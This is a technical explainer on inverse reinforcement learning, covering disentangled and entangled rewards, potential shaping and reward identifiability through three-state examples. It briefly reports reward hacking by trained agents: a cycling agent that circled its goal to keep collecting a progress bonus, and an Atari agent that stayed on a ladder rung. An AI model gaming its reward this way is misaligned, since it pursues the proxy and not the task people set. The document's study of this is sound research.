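# Disentangled and entangled reward functions: when a learned reward captures the goal and transfers to new dynamics

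## Rewards, policies and what inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Suppose a driver takes the same detour every morning. The driver may like the detour itself or may want to reach a bakery it leads to. As long as the roads stay the same, both explanations predict the same trips, so observing more trips does not help tell them apart. If the council opens a direct road to the bakery, the explanations predict different trips, because only a driver who wants to reach the bakery would switch to the new road.

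Researchers write such explanations down as reward functions, which attach a number to each situation, or to each act, according to how much the agent values it. A reward for being at the bakery still yields the right trips after the roads have changed, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward of that kind disentangled. A reward for the detour is entangled with the road map under which the observer happened to watch. ("Disentangled" also names separated factors in representation learning, and separated quality and length scores in reward models for language models; neither sense applies here.)

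### States, actions and values

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s. This rule is called the dynamics; for the driver, it is the road map. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The MDP also has a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size.

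Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards that depend on the state, r(s), on the state and the action, r(s,a), and on the whole transition, r(s,a,s'). The choice matters for the driver because a reward for being at the bakery depends only on the state, while a reward for turning left at the lights also depends on the action.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent who starts in s and follows the policy. Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent who first takes action a and only then follows the policy. One equation links them:

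Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

Much of the difficulty in IRL comes from this equation. The agent chooses actions by Q, which adds an action's immediate reward to the rewards it leads to later. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell the two parts of the sum apart. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the field.

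### An expert who sometimes picks the worse action

In the textbook problem, the agent maximises expected discounted reward, and there is always an optimal policy that picks one action per state. Watching such an agent reveals little about its reward, because each choice shows only that the action was at least as good as the alternatives, not by how much. Where two actions tie, there is also more than one optimal policy. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman had already run into this problem in 1964, as Cao and colleagues recount.

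Theorists therefore usually assume an entropy-regularised expert. The entropy of a policy in a state, H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how random the choice is; it is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The expert maximises the discounted sum of reward plus λH, where the number λ, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. Cao and colleagues work through the solution. At temperature 1 it is

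V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

where V and Q now include the entropy bonuses still to come. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). This difference is the advantage of the action: how far it falls short of the expert's optimum in that state. The optimum is a mixture of actions that also earns a bonus for being a mixture, so even the best single action has an advantage slightly below zero.

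Under this assumption, the optimal policy is unique, because the entropy term splits probability evenly between tied actions. The frequencies of actions also show how strongly the expert prefers one to another, because log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). For example, an expert who picks a ten times as often as b values a more highly than b by log 10, or about 2.3 units. An observer can get the frequencies by counting. Every action has some positive probability, so if the expert can get from any state to any other, every state and action appears many times in a long enough record, and the observed shares converge on π.

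The entropy-regularised model also has a practical motive, given in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022): people often act suboptimally in complex tasks. If a model assumes perfect optimality, a single wrong turn can rule out every reward except trivial ones. The entropy-regularised model instead treats the wrong turn as a random slip with a small but positive probability.

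The same formula follows from a different starting point, which the computer scientist Brian Ziebart introduced. Behaviour is described by features (distance kept, speed, lane changes), and the aim is to find a policy that matches the expert's expected discounted feature totals. Many policies will match, so the one chosen is the one with the most entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of a reward function, and the chosen policy is the entropy-regularised expert for that reward. They use causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices given the states so far. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also give a bonus to actions with uncertain outcomes, which would bias the model towards risk.

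The drawback of this assumption is that it commits the observer to a fixed model of mistakes, in which errors are random and become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. A driver who wrongly believes that a detour is quicker makes the same error every morning, and an observer using this model will conclude that the driver prefers the detour.

### The three-state world

In a small example, an agent in state S can take action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B. In A and B, both actions lead back to S. The reward depends only on the current state and is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

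The choice in A and in B makes no difference, so the expert splits it evenly and earns an entropy bonus of log 2. Hence V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(S) + log 2 and V(B) = −1 + 0.9 V(S) + log 2. Subtracting one from the other leaves V(A) − V(B) = 2. Action a reaches A one step later and action b reaches B one step later, so

Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

and the expert picks a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.858. Solving for V(S) as well gives the rest:

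| State and action | Leads to | Reward | Q | V | Advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, a | A | 0 | 8.67 | 8.83 | −0.15 | 0.858 |
| S, b | B | 0 | 6.87 | 8.83 | −1.95 | 0.142 |
| A, either action | S | +1 | 8.94 | 9.64 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| B, either action | S | −1 | 6.94 | 7.64 | −0.69 | 0.5 |

The values look large for a world whose highest reward is 1. Of the 8.83 in S, about 3.4 is expected reward and the other 5.4 is the bonus for randomness, both summed over an endless future.

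If the rewards in A and B shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, the gap in Q falls to 0.18 and the expert picks a only 54.5 per cent of the time. Without the entropy term, the expert would always pick a in both cases, and an observer could not tell a strong preference from a weak one. But rewards of +2 and −2 at temperature 2 also give a 0.858 probability of picking a, so the frequencies measure preferences only relative to the temperature. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature.

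### Why a reward should outlast a copied policy

IRL reverses this calculation. Arora and Doshi define it as finding the reward that best explains an expert's behaviour, given an MDP without its reward and either the expert's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. In one well-known success, engineers recorded an expert helicopter operator, inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

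The obvious alternative is direct imitation learning, which skips the reward and learns the mapping from states to actions, usually by supervised learning on the demonstrations. It is simpler and is enough for some tasks. But Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where blindly following the expert's trajectory would not work because the traffic is different every time.

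Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the problem of IRL for machine learning. Arora and Doshi credit him with the argument for transfer, which is that a slight change in the environment, even in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned policy unusable but leaves the reward as good as it was. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the field its first algorithms. It is also the source of the field's slogan, that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in Jordan Alexander, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018).

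In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument against econometric models fitted to past behaviour. He argued that people's decision rules are best responses to the government policies in force, so a change of policy changes the rules and therefore the model. Cao and colleagues give this critique as their reason for wanting the specific reward that an agent faces, not just any reward that reproduces the observed behaviour.

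A policy is calculated from the reward and the dynamics. Suppose someone swaps the roads in the three-state world, so that a now leads to B and b to A. A learner who copied the expert's policy still picks a with probability 0.858 and mostly lands in B. A learner who has the reward (+1 in A, −1 in B) and the new road map recalculates the policy and picks b with probability 0.858. The reward hasn't changed, but the copied policy still reflects the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore call the policy a less portable representation.

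This is a good argument about the expert's true reward, but it applies to an inferred reward only if the inference has found the right one. Abbeel and Ng write that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the "presupposition" that reward is the most transferable definition of a task, but their own algorithm does not need it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they search for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. That policy's expected discounted reward is then within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are (within a bound on their size). They say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The guarantee compares the two policies under the same dynamics, so it does not apply when the dynamics change.

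*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. For example, if the task in the three-state world is to visit A and B in turn, the state doesn't record which one the agent visited last when it is back in S. No reward on states and actions can therefore make strict alternation better than every other way of behaving. For tasks like this, the state must include more information before there is a reward to recover.

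### Two ambiguities

Even when a suitable reward exists, demonstrations can leave it ambiguous. Fu and colleagues distinguish two sources of this ambiguity: many policies can fit a set of demonstrations, and many rewards can fit a single policy.

More data and a model of the expert reduce uncertainty about the expert's policy. If the expert chooses a in nine of ten visits to S, the probability of a could be 0.858, but it could also be 0.8 or 0.95. The observer also has no data on what the expert would do in states it never entered. Under the entropy-regularised model, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, so in principle the observer can recover the policy by counting the expert's choices over enough visits. Theorists often assume that the policy is known perfectly.

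The doubt about the reward survives perfect knowledge of the policy. For an expert without the entropy term, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which state-only rewards make a policy optimal. If the policy picks action a₁ in every state, the condition is

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

where R lists the rewards of the states, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is just the list of values V, so the condition requires that a₁ lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action does. For an expert in the three-state world who always picks a, it boils down to r(A) ≥ r(B). A reward of zero everywhere passes, as The Gradient notes it does for any policy whatever. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they propose to choose, among the rewards that pass, one that separates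 the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. That yields an answer, but the preference for sharp separation is the researcher's, and nothing in the expert's behaviour vouches for it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes this as a common response to the problem: add assumptions until only one reward is left.

Entropy regularisation rules out the all-zero reward here, since an expert with that reward would pick a and b equally often. But the expert could still be like the driver who likes the detour, and be rewarded for the action itself. If the reward is 1.8 for taking action a in S and zero for everything else, A and B are equally valuable, but Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) is still 1.8 and the expert still picks a with probability 0.858. An observer could not tell this reward from the true one, even with unlimited data from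 this world.

Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the reward is needed only to compute an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough. In the original three-state world, the reward for taking action a meets that standard.

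The payment of 1.8 also passes the usual test of accuracy. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number, because different rewards can have the same optimal policy. Counting the states where the two policies differ is not much better, since a mistake in a single state can ruin the task. They recommend the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the expert's policy and the policy the learned reward produces. For the payment of 1.8, this error is exactly zero in the world where the observer watched the expert. But with the roads swapped, the learner who maximises this payment heads for B 86 per cent of the time, just like the learner who copied the policy.

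## What makes a reward disentangled or entangled

### A definition with two parameters

Fu and colleagues define a disentangled reward by the behaviour it produces. Let r be the true reward and r' a learned one, and let 𝒯 be a set of dynamics over the same states and actions. Write π*(r,T) for the optimal policy under reward r and dynamics T. Then r' is disentangled with respect to r and 𝒯 if

π*(r',T) = π*(r,T) for every T in 𝒯

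The two rewards can be very different, as long as the policies match. Fu and colleagues use the word "entangled" without formally defining it. The natural counterpart to a disentangled reward is one that gives the right policy under the training dynamics but a wrong one under some other dynamics in 𝒯. A reward that gives the wrong policy even in training is wrong, but not entangled in this sense.

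Whether a reward is disentangled or entangled depends on the set 𝒯. For example, suppose a wind sometimes blows the agent back to A when it leaves A or B, with the same probability from either. A and B still differ only in the reward collected there, so V(A) − V(B) is still 2 and the true reward still leads the agent to pick a in S with probability 0.858. The reward of 1.8 for action a in S leads to the same probability, so it is disentangled for the set of all such windy worlds. It becomes entangled if the set also includes the world with swapped roads.

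*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of an agent that learns to bake a cake from a demonstration in one kitchen and then has to bake in another, which may have options the first lacked. Saying that an algorithm learns disentangled rewards is therefore incomplete without specifying the set of dynamics.

The definition also depends on what "optimal" means. Fu and colleagues use the entropy-regularised sense, in which the optimal policy depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the three-state world raises the probability of a from 0.858 to 0.973, so the doubled reward is not disentangled from the original. It would be disentangled for a textbook agent, which gets no bonus for randomness.

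Requiring exact equality is strict, because even a small error counts as a failure. Suppose the roads become slippery instead of swapped, so that a leads to A nine times in ten and to B otherwise, and b does the reverse. The gap in Q under the true reward shrinks from 1.8 to 1.44, and the correct probability of a falls to 0.808. An agent that maximises the payment still picks a with probability 0.858, so the payment fails by the definition, as it does with swapped roads. But an agent that starts in S loses only about 0.045 in discounted return on the slippery roads, compared with about 6.8 on the swapped ones, counting both the true reward and the entropy bonuses.

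Fu and colleagues mention that their definition could be extended to cover degrees of suboptimality, but they don't develop the idea. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) do so in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, its optimal policy achieves a return within ε of the best possible, as measured by the expert's true reward. The same ε applies to the whole set, so the worst case determines it. In total discounted return from S, the reward of 1.8 is 0.05-transferable to the slippery world, but a set that includes the swapped world requires an ε of 6.8.

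At ε = 0, the two definitions agree for an entropy-regularised agent that visits every state, because such an agent has only one optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider exact transfer unrealistic for anyone learning from a finite set of demonstrations. The exact definition is still better for finding the source of entanglement, because it separates errors of principle from errors of measurement.

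### Bonuses that cancel out

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but the bonuses can backfire. Much of the theory of entangled rewards grew out of this practical problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts an example from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting the bonus indefinitely without arriving.

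Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe, and traced some well-known failures to bonuses of any other kind. The safe form is

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. An agent receives the (discounted) potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. If Φ is higher near the goal, the cyclist earns something by approaching but has to return it on the way out. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping.

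To see why shaping is harmless, add up the bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each discounted by its time step:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same happens at each later state, so after n steps the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as n grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀).

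The agent can't choose its starting state, so potential shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the differences between actions don't change, and neither do the action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent. This holds for any dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats potential shaping as the counterpart of a gradient, because the total shaping reward over any finite path depends only on where the path starts, where it ends and how long it is.

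If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(s_n) remains in the shaped return, and the agent may be able to influence it by choosing where to stop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting Φ to zero in every terminal state. It also warns that a closed loop can earn a shaping reward, contrary to a common claim. With Φ = −10 everywhere and γ = 0.9, shaping gives −9 + 10 = +1 at every step, including those in a loop. In an endless task this doesn't change which policy is best, because every step on any other route also gets +1. Adding a constant to a reward is therefore a special case of shaping.

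The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If a bonus F(s,a,s') does not have the potential form, then there are dynamics T and a reward R for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. So a bonus of the potential form is the only safe choice for someone who knows neither the dynamics nor the reward. *Calculus on MDPs* extends the result to some cases in which the designer knows which transitions are possible.

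When the dynamics are known exactly and will stay the same, more changes to the reward leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one kind, S'-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. It can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action and assign any reward to transitions that never happen. In the three-state world no road leads from A to B, so a learned reward could assign 1,000 to that trip and still fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. If someone then builds the road, the agent will take it at every opportunity. Such a reward is entangled because a large part of it never applied in the training world.

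### How a bonus gets stuck to an action

Whether a shaped reward transfers to new dynamics depends on which variables the learned reward can use, even though potential shaping itself preserves the policy under every dynamics.

In the three-state world, set Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Adding the shaping term to the true reward gives

S to A: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9
S to B: 0 − 0.9 × 1 − 0 = −0.9
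A to S: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
B to S: −1 + 0 + 1 = 0

The agent now earns all its reward for the trip to A or B and none for being there. This reward transfers as long as it is a function of the trip. With the roads swapped, a takes the agent from S to B and earns −0.9, while b takes it from S to A and earns +0.9, so the agent picks b, the correct action, with probability 0.858.

But many algorithms learn a reward on states and actions, r̂(s,a). In the original world, a always leads from S to A, so the learner can assign the same rewards with r̂(S,a) = +0.9 and r̂(S,b) = −0.9. No trajectory from that world can show whether the reward is for the trip or for the action. When the roads are swapped, r̂ still assigns +0.9 to a, even though a now leads to B.

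Fu and colleagues give the general form. If the dynamics are deterministic and T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to, the learner can end up with

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

The training dynamics now sit inside the reward. Suppose the dynamics change to T'. The shaping that would cancel out in the new world is γΦ(T'(s,a)) − Φ(s), and the learned reward differs from it by

γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))]

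This difference varies from action to action and need not telescope. In the swapped world it is 0.9 × (1 + 1) = +1.8 for a and −1.8 for b. The true reward favours b there by 1.8 and the leftover bonus favours a by 3.6, so the agent favours a by 1.8, just as it did before the swap.

With random dynamics, the average of Φ(s') over the possible next states replaces Φ(T(s,a)). Skalse and Abate point out that restricting rewards to states and actions still allows shaping, because γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) is a function of state and action for any potential Φ. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) uses the same construction to explain why rewards from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, fail when reused under new dynamics.

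The reward of 1.8 for action a is also of this kind. It comes from shaping the true reward with Φ(S) = −4.74, Φ(A) = −3.26 and Φ(B) = −5.26, then recording the shaped reward for each action. In the driver example, the observer has moved the bakery's value to the turn that used to lead there.

### The advantage as a reward

The extreme case is to use the expert's own value function V as the potential. Shaping then turns the reward into

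r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

which is the advantage, or log π(a|s) at temperature 1. This reward matters in practice because a simple learning method can arrive at it. Fu and colleagues show that the plainest version of their own algorithm, with a reward free to depend on state and action, has the advantage as its optimum. They call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward.

They explain that it judges every action by the optimal policy of the training world, and report that in experiments it merely encouraged agents to mimic the expert. For an entropy-regularised agent at temperature 1, one can show that the mimicry is exact. Suppose that, under the reward log π(a|s), all states have value zero. Then the future adds nothing to any action, so Q(s,a) = log π(a|s), and the value of a state is

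log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

The supposition is consistent, and it is correct because the value equation has only one solution. The agent then picks each action with probability exp(Q − V) = π(a|s), which is the expert's policy. This calculation doesn't use the dynamics, so an agent that maximises the advantage will copy the expert in every world with the same states and actions, whatever its dynamics.

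So in the swapped world the agent does no better than a copied policy. It collects an average true reward of −0.716 per choice, while an agent with the true reward would collect +0.716. The table shows what each reward function gives for the choice in S and what happens after the swap.

| Reward | Paid for a and b, original roads | Paid for a and b, swapped roads | Probability of a, swapped roads | True reward per choice, swapped roads |
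|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r(s) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.142 | +0.716 |
| Shaped, as a function of (s,s') | +0.9 and −0.9 | −0.9 and +0.9 | 0.142 | +0.716 |
| Shaped, as a function of (s,a) | +0.9 and −0.9 | +0.9 and −0.9 | 0.858 | −0.716 |
| Advantage | −0.153 and −1.953 | −0.153 and −1.953 | 0.858 | −0.716 |

The two shaped rewards assign the same values to every trip in training, so no one could tell them apart by testing them only in the original world.

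The advantage works no better as a reward for a textbook agent without the entropy bonus. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and all others have less, so the agent never has a reason to accept a loss now for a later gain. This removes the planning that was the point of learning a reward. It also makes the advantage fragile even under the original dynamics. Marklund and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Bradley Knox and others that the exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on a learned approximation to it did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. One plausible mechanism is that a tiny overestimate along some loop gives the agent a small reward at every step for circling, while finishing the task gives it no further reward.

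### Must a disentangled reward depend only on the state?

In these examples the trouble comes from letting the reward depend on actions. Fu and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from this, which they state as Theorem 5.2: if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled for all dynamics, then it must be a function of the state only. (Their Theorem 5.1 goes the other way and gives conditions under which a state-only reward learned in one world is disentangled for all.)

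Theorem 5.2 is false as stated. The shaped reward in the second row of the table is a counterexample because it depends on the next state but, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, gives the right policy under all dynamics. A simpler counterexample is a true reward that depends on actions, such as one that penalizes fuel use. It gives the same policy as itself under all dynamics, so it is disentangled with respect to itself, but it is not state-only. Theorem 5.2 does not assume that the true reward is state-only, although the appendix introduces both theorems as results about that case. Adding the assumption rules out the fuel example but not the shaped reward.

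The three-state world comes from the proof in the appendix, which uses γ = 1. Fu and colleagues move the rewards of +1 and −1 from the return trips onto the actions a and b in S, which corresponds to the potential 0, 1 and −1. They then swap the roads, and the agent repeatedly goes to B. This shows that some action-dependent rewards fit the training world but fail in another. That is a good reason to worry about any algorithm that can choose among such rewards, because the expert's behaviour doesn't rule out the bad ones. But one bad example can't prove the theorem, which is about every reward that depends on an action or a next state.

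Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeat the error in *f-IRL*, where they restate the theorem and refer to Fu and colleagues for the proof. The error does not affect their method, because it learns state-only rewards and its claim of robustness relies on Theorem 5.1.

Let d(s,a,s') be the learned reward minus the true one. For an entropy-regularised agent with at least two actions, the two rewards give the same policy under dynamics T exactly when there is a potential Φ such that, for every state s and action a, d(s,a,s') and γΦ(s') − Φ(s) have the same average over next states s' drawn from T. The potential may be different for each T.

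In worlds where action a always leaves the agent in place, d(s,a,s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s), so d determines Φ, and Φ is the same in all these worlds. The other action, b, can lead from any state to any other, so d(s,b,s') must equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for every pair of states. Swapping a and b gives the same result for a, and the two potentials are equal because a world where both actions leave the agent in place belongs to both cases. Hence a reward is disentangled for all dynamics if and only if it equals the true reward plus a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in which the next state s' is still a variable.

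If neither reward may depend on the next state, then γΦ(s') can't vary with s', so Φ is constant and the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a stronger result from their earlier work. For rewards on states and actions, identifying the true reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning a set that contains some dynamics and all sufficiently small variations on it. Small changes in all directions are therefore enough to expose an entangled reward of this type, without swapping the roads, although the loss may then be small too.

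A narrower version of Theorem 5.2 still holds. If the true reward is state-only and the learned reward may depend on the state and action but not on the next state, then a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The appendix example illustrates a case close to this one.

More rewards are disentangled for a standard agent without entropy regularisation. Skalse and Abate construct two rewards that are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The first is then 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and the second swaps these values. Under any dynamics, both rewards favour policies that take a₁ in s₁ often and early, so they rank all policies in the same order. But no combination of shaping and rescaling turns one into the other. An entropy-regularised agent would generally behave differently under the two rewards, because they differ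 in how strongly they favour a₁.

Despite the theorem, a state-only reward can be entangled if the true reward depends on actions. Suppose the true reward in the three-state world includes a penalty of 0.5 for taking b in S. The expert then picks a with probability 0.909, and a state-only reward of +1.28 in A and −1.28 in B reproduces that policy exactly. If the two actions then swap destinations, so that b leads to A, the true reward gives b a probability of 0.786. The state-only reward gives it 0.909, because it represents the penalty on b as a larger difference in reward between A and B. The state-only reward is therefore entangled by the definition.

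Even a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics may fail when the discount factor changes, because shaping cancels only for the discount factor it was built with. With the shaped reward in the second row of the table, an agent with γ = 0.5 picks a in the original world with probability 0.858. Under the true reward, that agent would pick a with probability 0.731, because it gives less weight to what comes next. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if a model of the expert can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, it can't guarantee that the learned reward works under another discount factor.

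### Means and ends

The difference between disentangled and entangled rewards can be read in terms of an older distinction between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which are means to them. On this reading, a disentangled reward contains only terminal goals, and an entangled one also contains some instrumental goals. Marklund and colleagues use the verb "disentangle" for separating the two. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she wants to be healthy and finds vegetables unpleasant, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

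This reading fits the advantage very well. V(s') measures how useful it is to be in s', given the dynamics and later rewards, so shaping with V immediately rewards the agent for moving to a more useful state. Once those rewards are attached to actions, the agent keeps pursuing the means even when they no longer serve the end. In the swapped world, the agent still picks a, although a no longer leads to A.

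The reading fits less well for the shaped reward that remains a function of (s,s'). This reward gives 0.9 for moving from S to A and nothing for being in A, which would suggest that the goal is to make the move, regardless of the destination. Yet the reward is disentangled for all dynamics, because it later subtracts whatever it gives for progress. The definition compares policies, so it can't distinguish a reward for reaching the goal from a reward for steps toward it that is later subtracted.

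Marklund and colleagues study learned rewards that add a state's value without later subtracting it. They define a learned reward r̂(s) as conflating reward and value if, up to rescaling and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r(s) + βV(s) for some β > 0. Their test case has three states. The common state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, which has reward −1, and can stay there or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

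When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always keeps moving receives an average reward of 0.97, the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns M/20 = 5 to the instrumental state. Under the learned reward, staying there forever yields 5 per step, while the full circuit yields only 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this result once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

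They also show how an ordinary method produces such rewards. Suppose people compare two possible steps from the same state and take into account where each will lead. If the algorithm assumes they compared only the rewards collected along the way, then with enough varied data it learns V itself, plus a constant. Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, in which agents played Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

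A conflated reward can ruin behaviour even without a change of dynamics, in the world where the algorithm learned it. In that case, the reward is wrong rather than entangled. This reward is also state-only. Leaving actions out of a reward prevents the algorithm from assigning instrumental value to actions, but a flawed model of human choices can still lead it to assign that value to states.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because some people want to perform certain actions for their own sake. If a driver enjoys the detour itself, the true reward is on the turn, and an observer who insisted on a state-only reward would wrongly conclude that he wants bread.

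## What one expert in one environment reveals about the reward

Suppose an observer knows everything that watching an expert can reveal: the exact policy π, the dynamics T, the discount factor γ and the temperature, which is 1 in the examples here. The driver who likes the detour and the driver who wants bread show that the observer can still be unsure of the reward. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much uncertainty remains when the expert is entropy-regularised.

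### Any value function will do

For such an expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing Q out as immediate reward plus discounted future value and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The observer knows every term on the right except V. If only one V could go with the observed policy, the reward would follow at once. But any function of the state will do. To see this, pick arbitrary numbers v(s), put them into the formula in place of V, and call the result r. Under this reward, an agent who expects v from the next state onwards has Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), so the value of state s is

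log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)) = v(s) + log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s)

The value equation has only one solution, as it did for the advantage, which is the case where v is zero everywhere. These are therefore the correct values for r, and the agent reproduces the expert's policy. Each function v gives one compatible reward, and there are no other compatible rewards.

The first term of the formula is the advantage. The other two are a shaping term with potential −V, averaged over next states and so attached to actions. An observer who knows the policy perfectly therefore knows the reward up to potential shaping, and has no information at all about the shaping. In the three-state world, these are some of the rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour:

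| Choice of V in S, A and B | Reward for a and b in S | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.83, 9.64, 7.64 (the true values) | 0 and 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 0 (the advantage) | −0.15 and −1.95 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 13.56, 12.90, 12.90 | 1.8 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18.30, 16.16, 18.16 | 3.6 and 0 | −1 | +1 |

An expert with the reward in the bottom row would rather be in B than in A. It still goes to A 86 per cent of the time, but only to get the 3.6 that comes with choosing a. So the observer can't even tell which place the expert prefers.

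According to Cao and colleagues, setting V to zero, or any other constant, amounts to assuming that the expert is myopic. If all states are equally valuable, the expert has no reason to look ahead, and the choice probabilities depend only on immediate rewards.

The same ambiguity also arises under some other models of the expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives it for a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ) but computes Q as if all later choices would be optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an extension to other bonuses for randomness that are steep enough to keep every action's probability above zero.

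### Which errors are harmless elsewhere

In the three-state world, a reward on states and actions has six entries, one for each of the two actions in each state. The policy gives only three independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state add up to one. The reward therefore has three free directions, one for the value V of each state. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk dimensions, of which the policy determines n(k − 1) and leaves n free. With 100 states and ten actions, for example, the policy determines 900 dimensions and leaves 100 free.

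Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the free directions as a subspace,

U_T = im(E − γT)

E copies V(s) to every action in state s, T averages V over the next states, and "im" means the image, the set of all outputs of E − γT. Any two compatible rewards differ by a member of U_T. The subspace has the subscript T because it depends on the dynamics.

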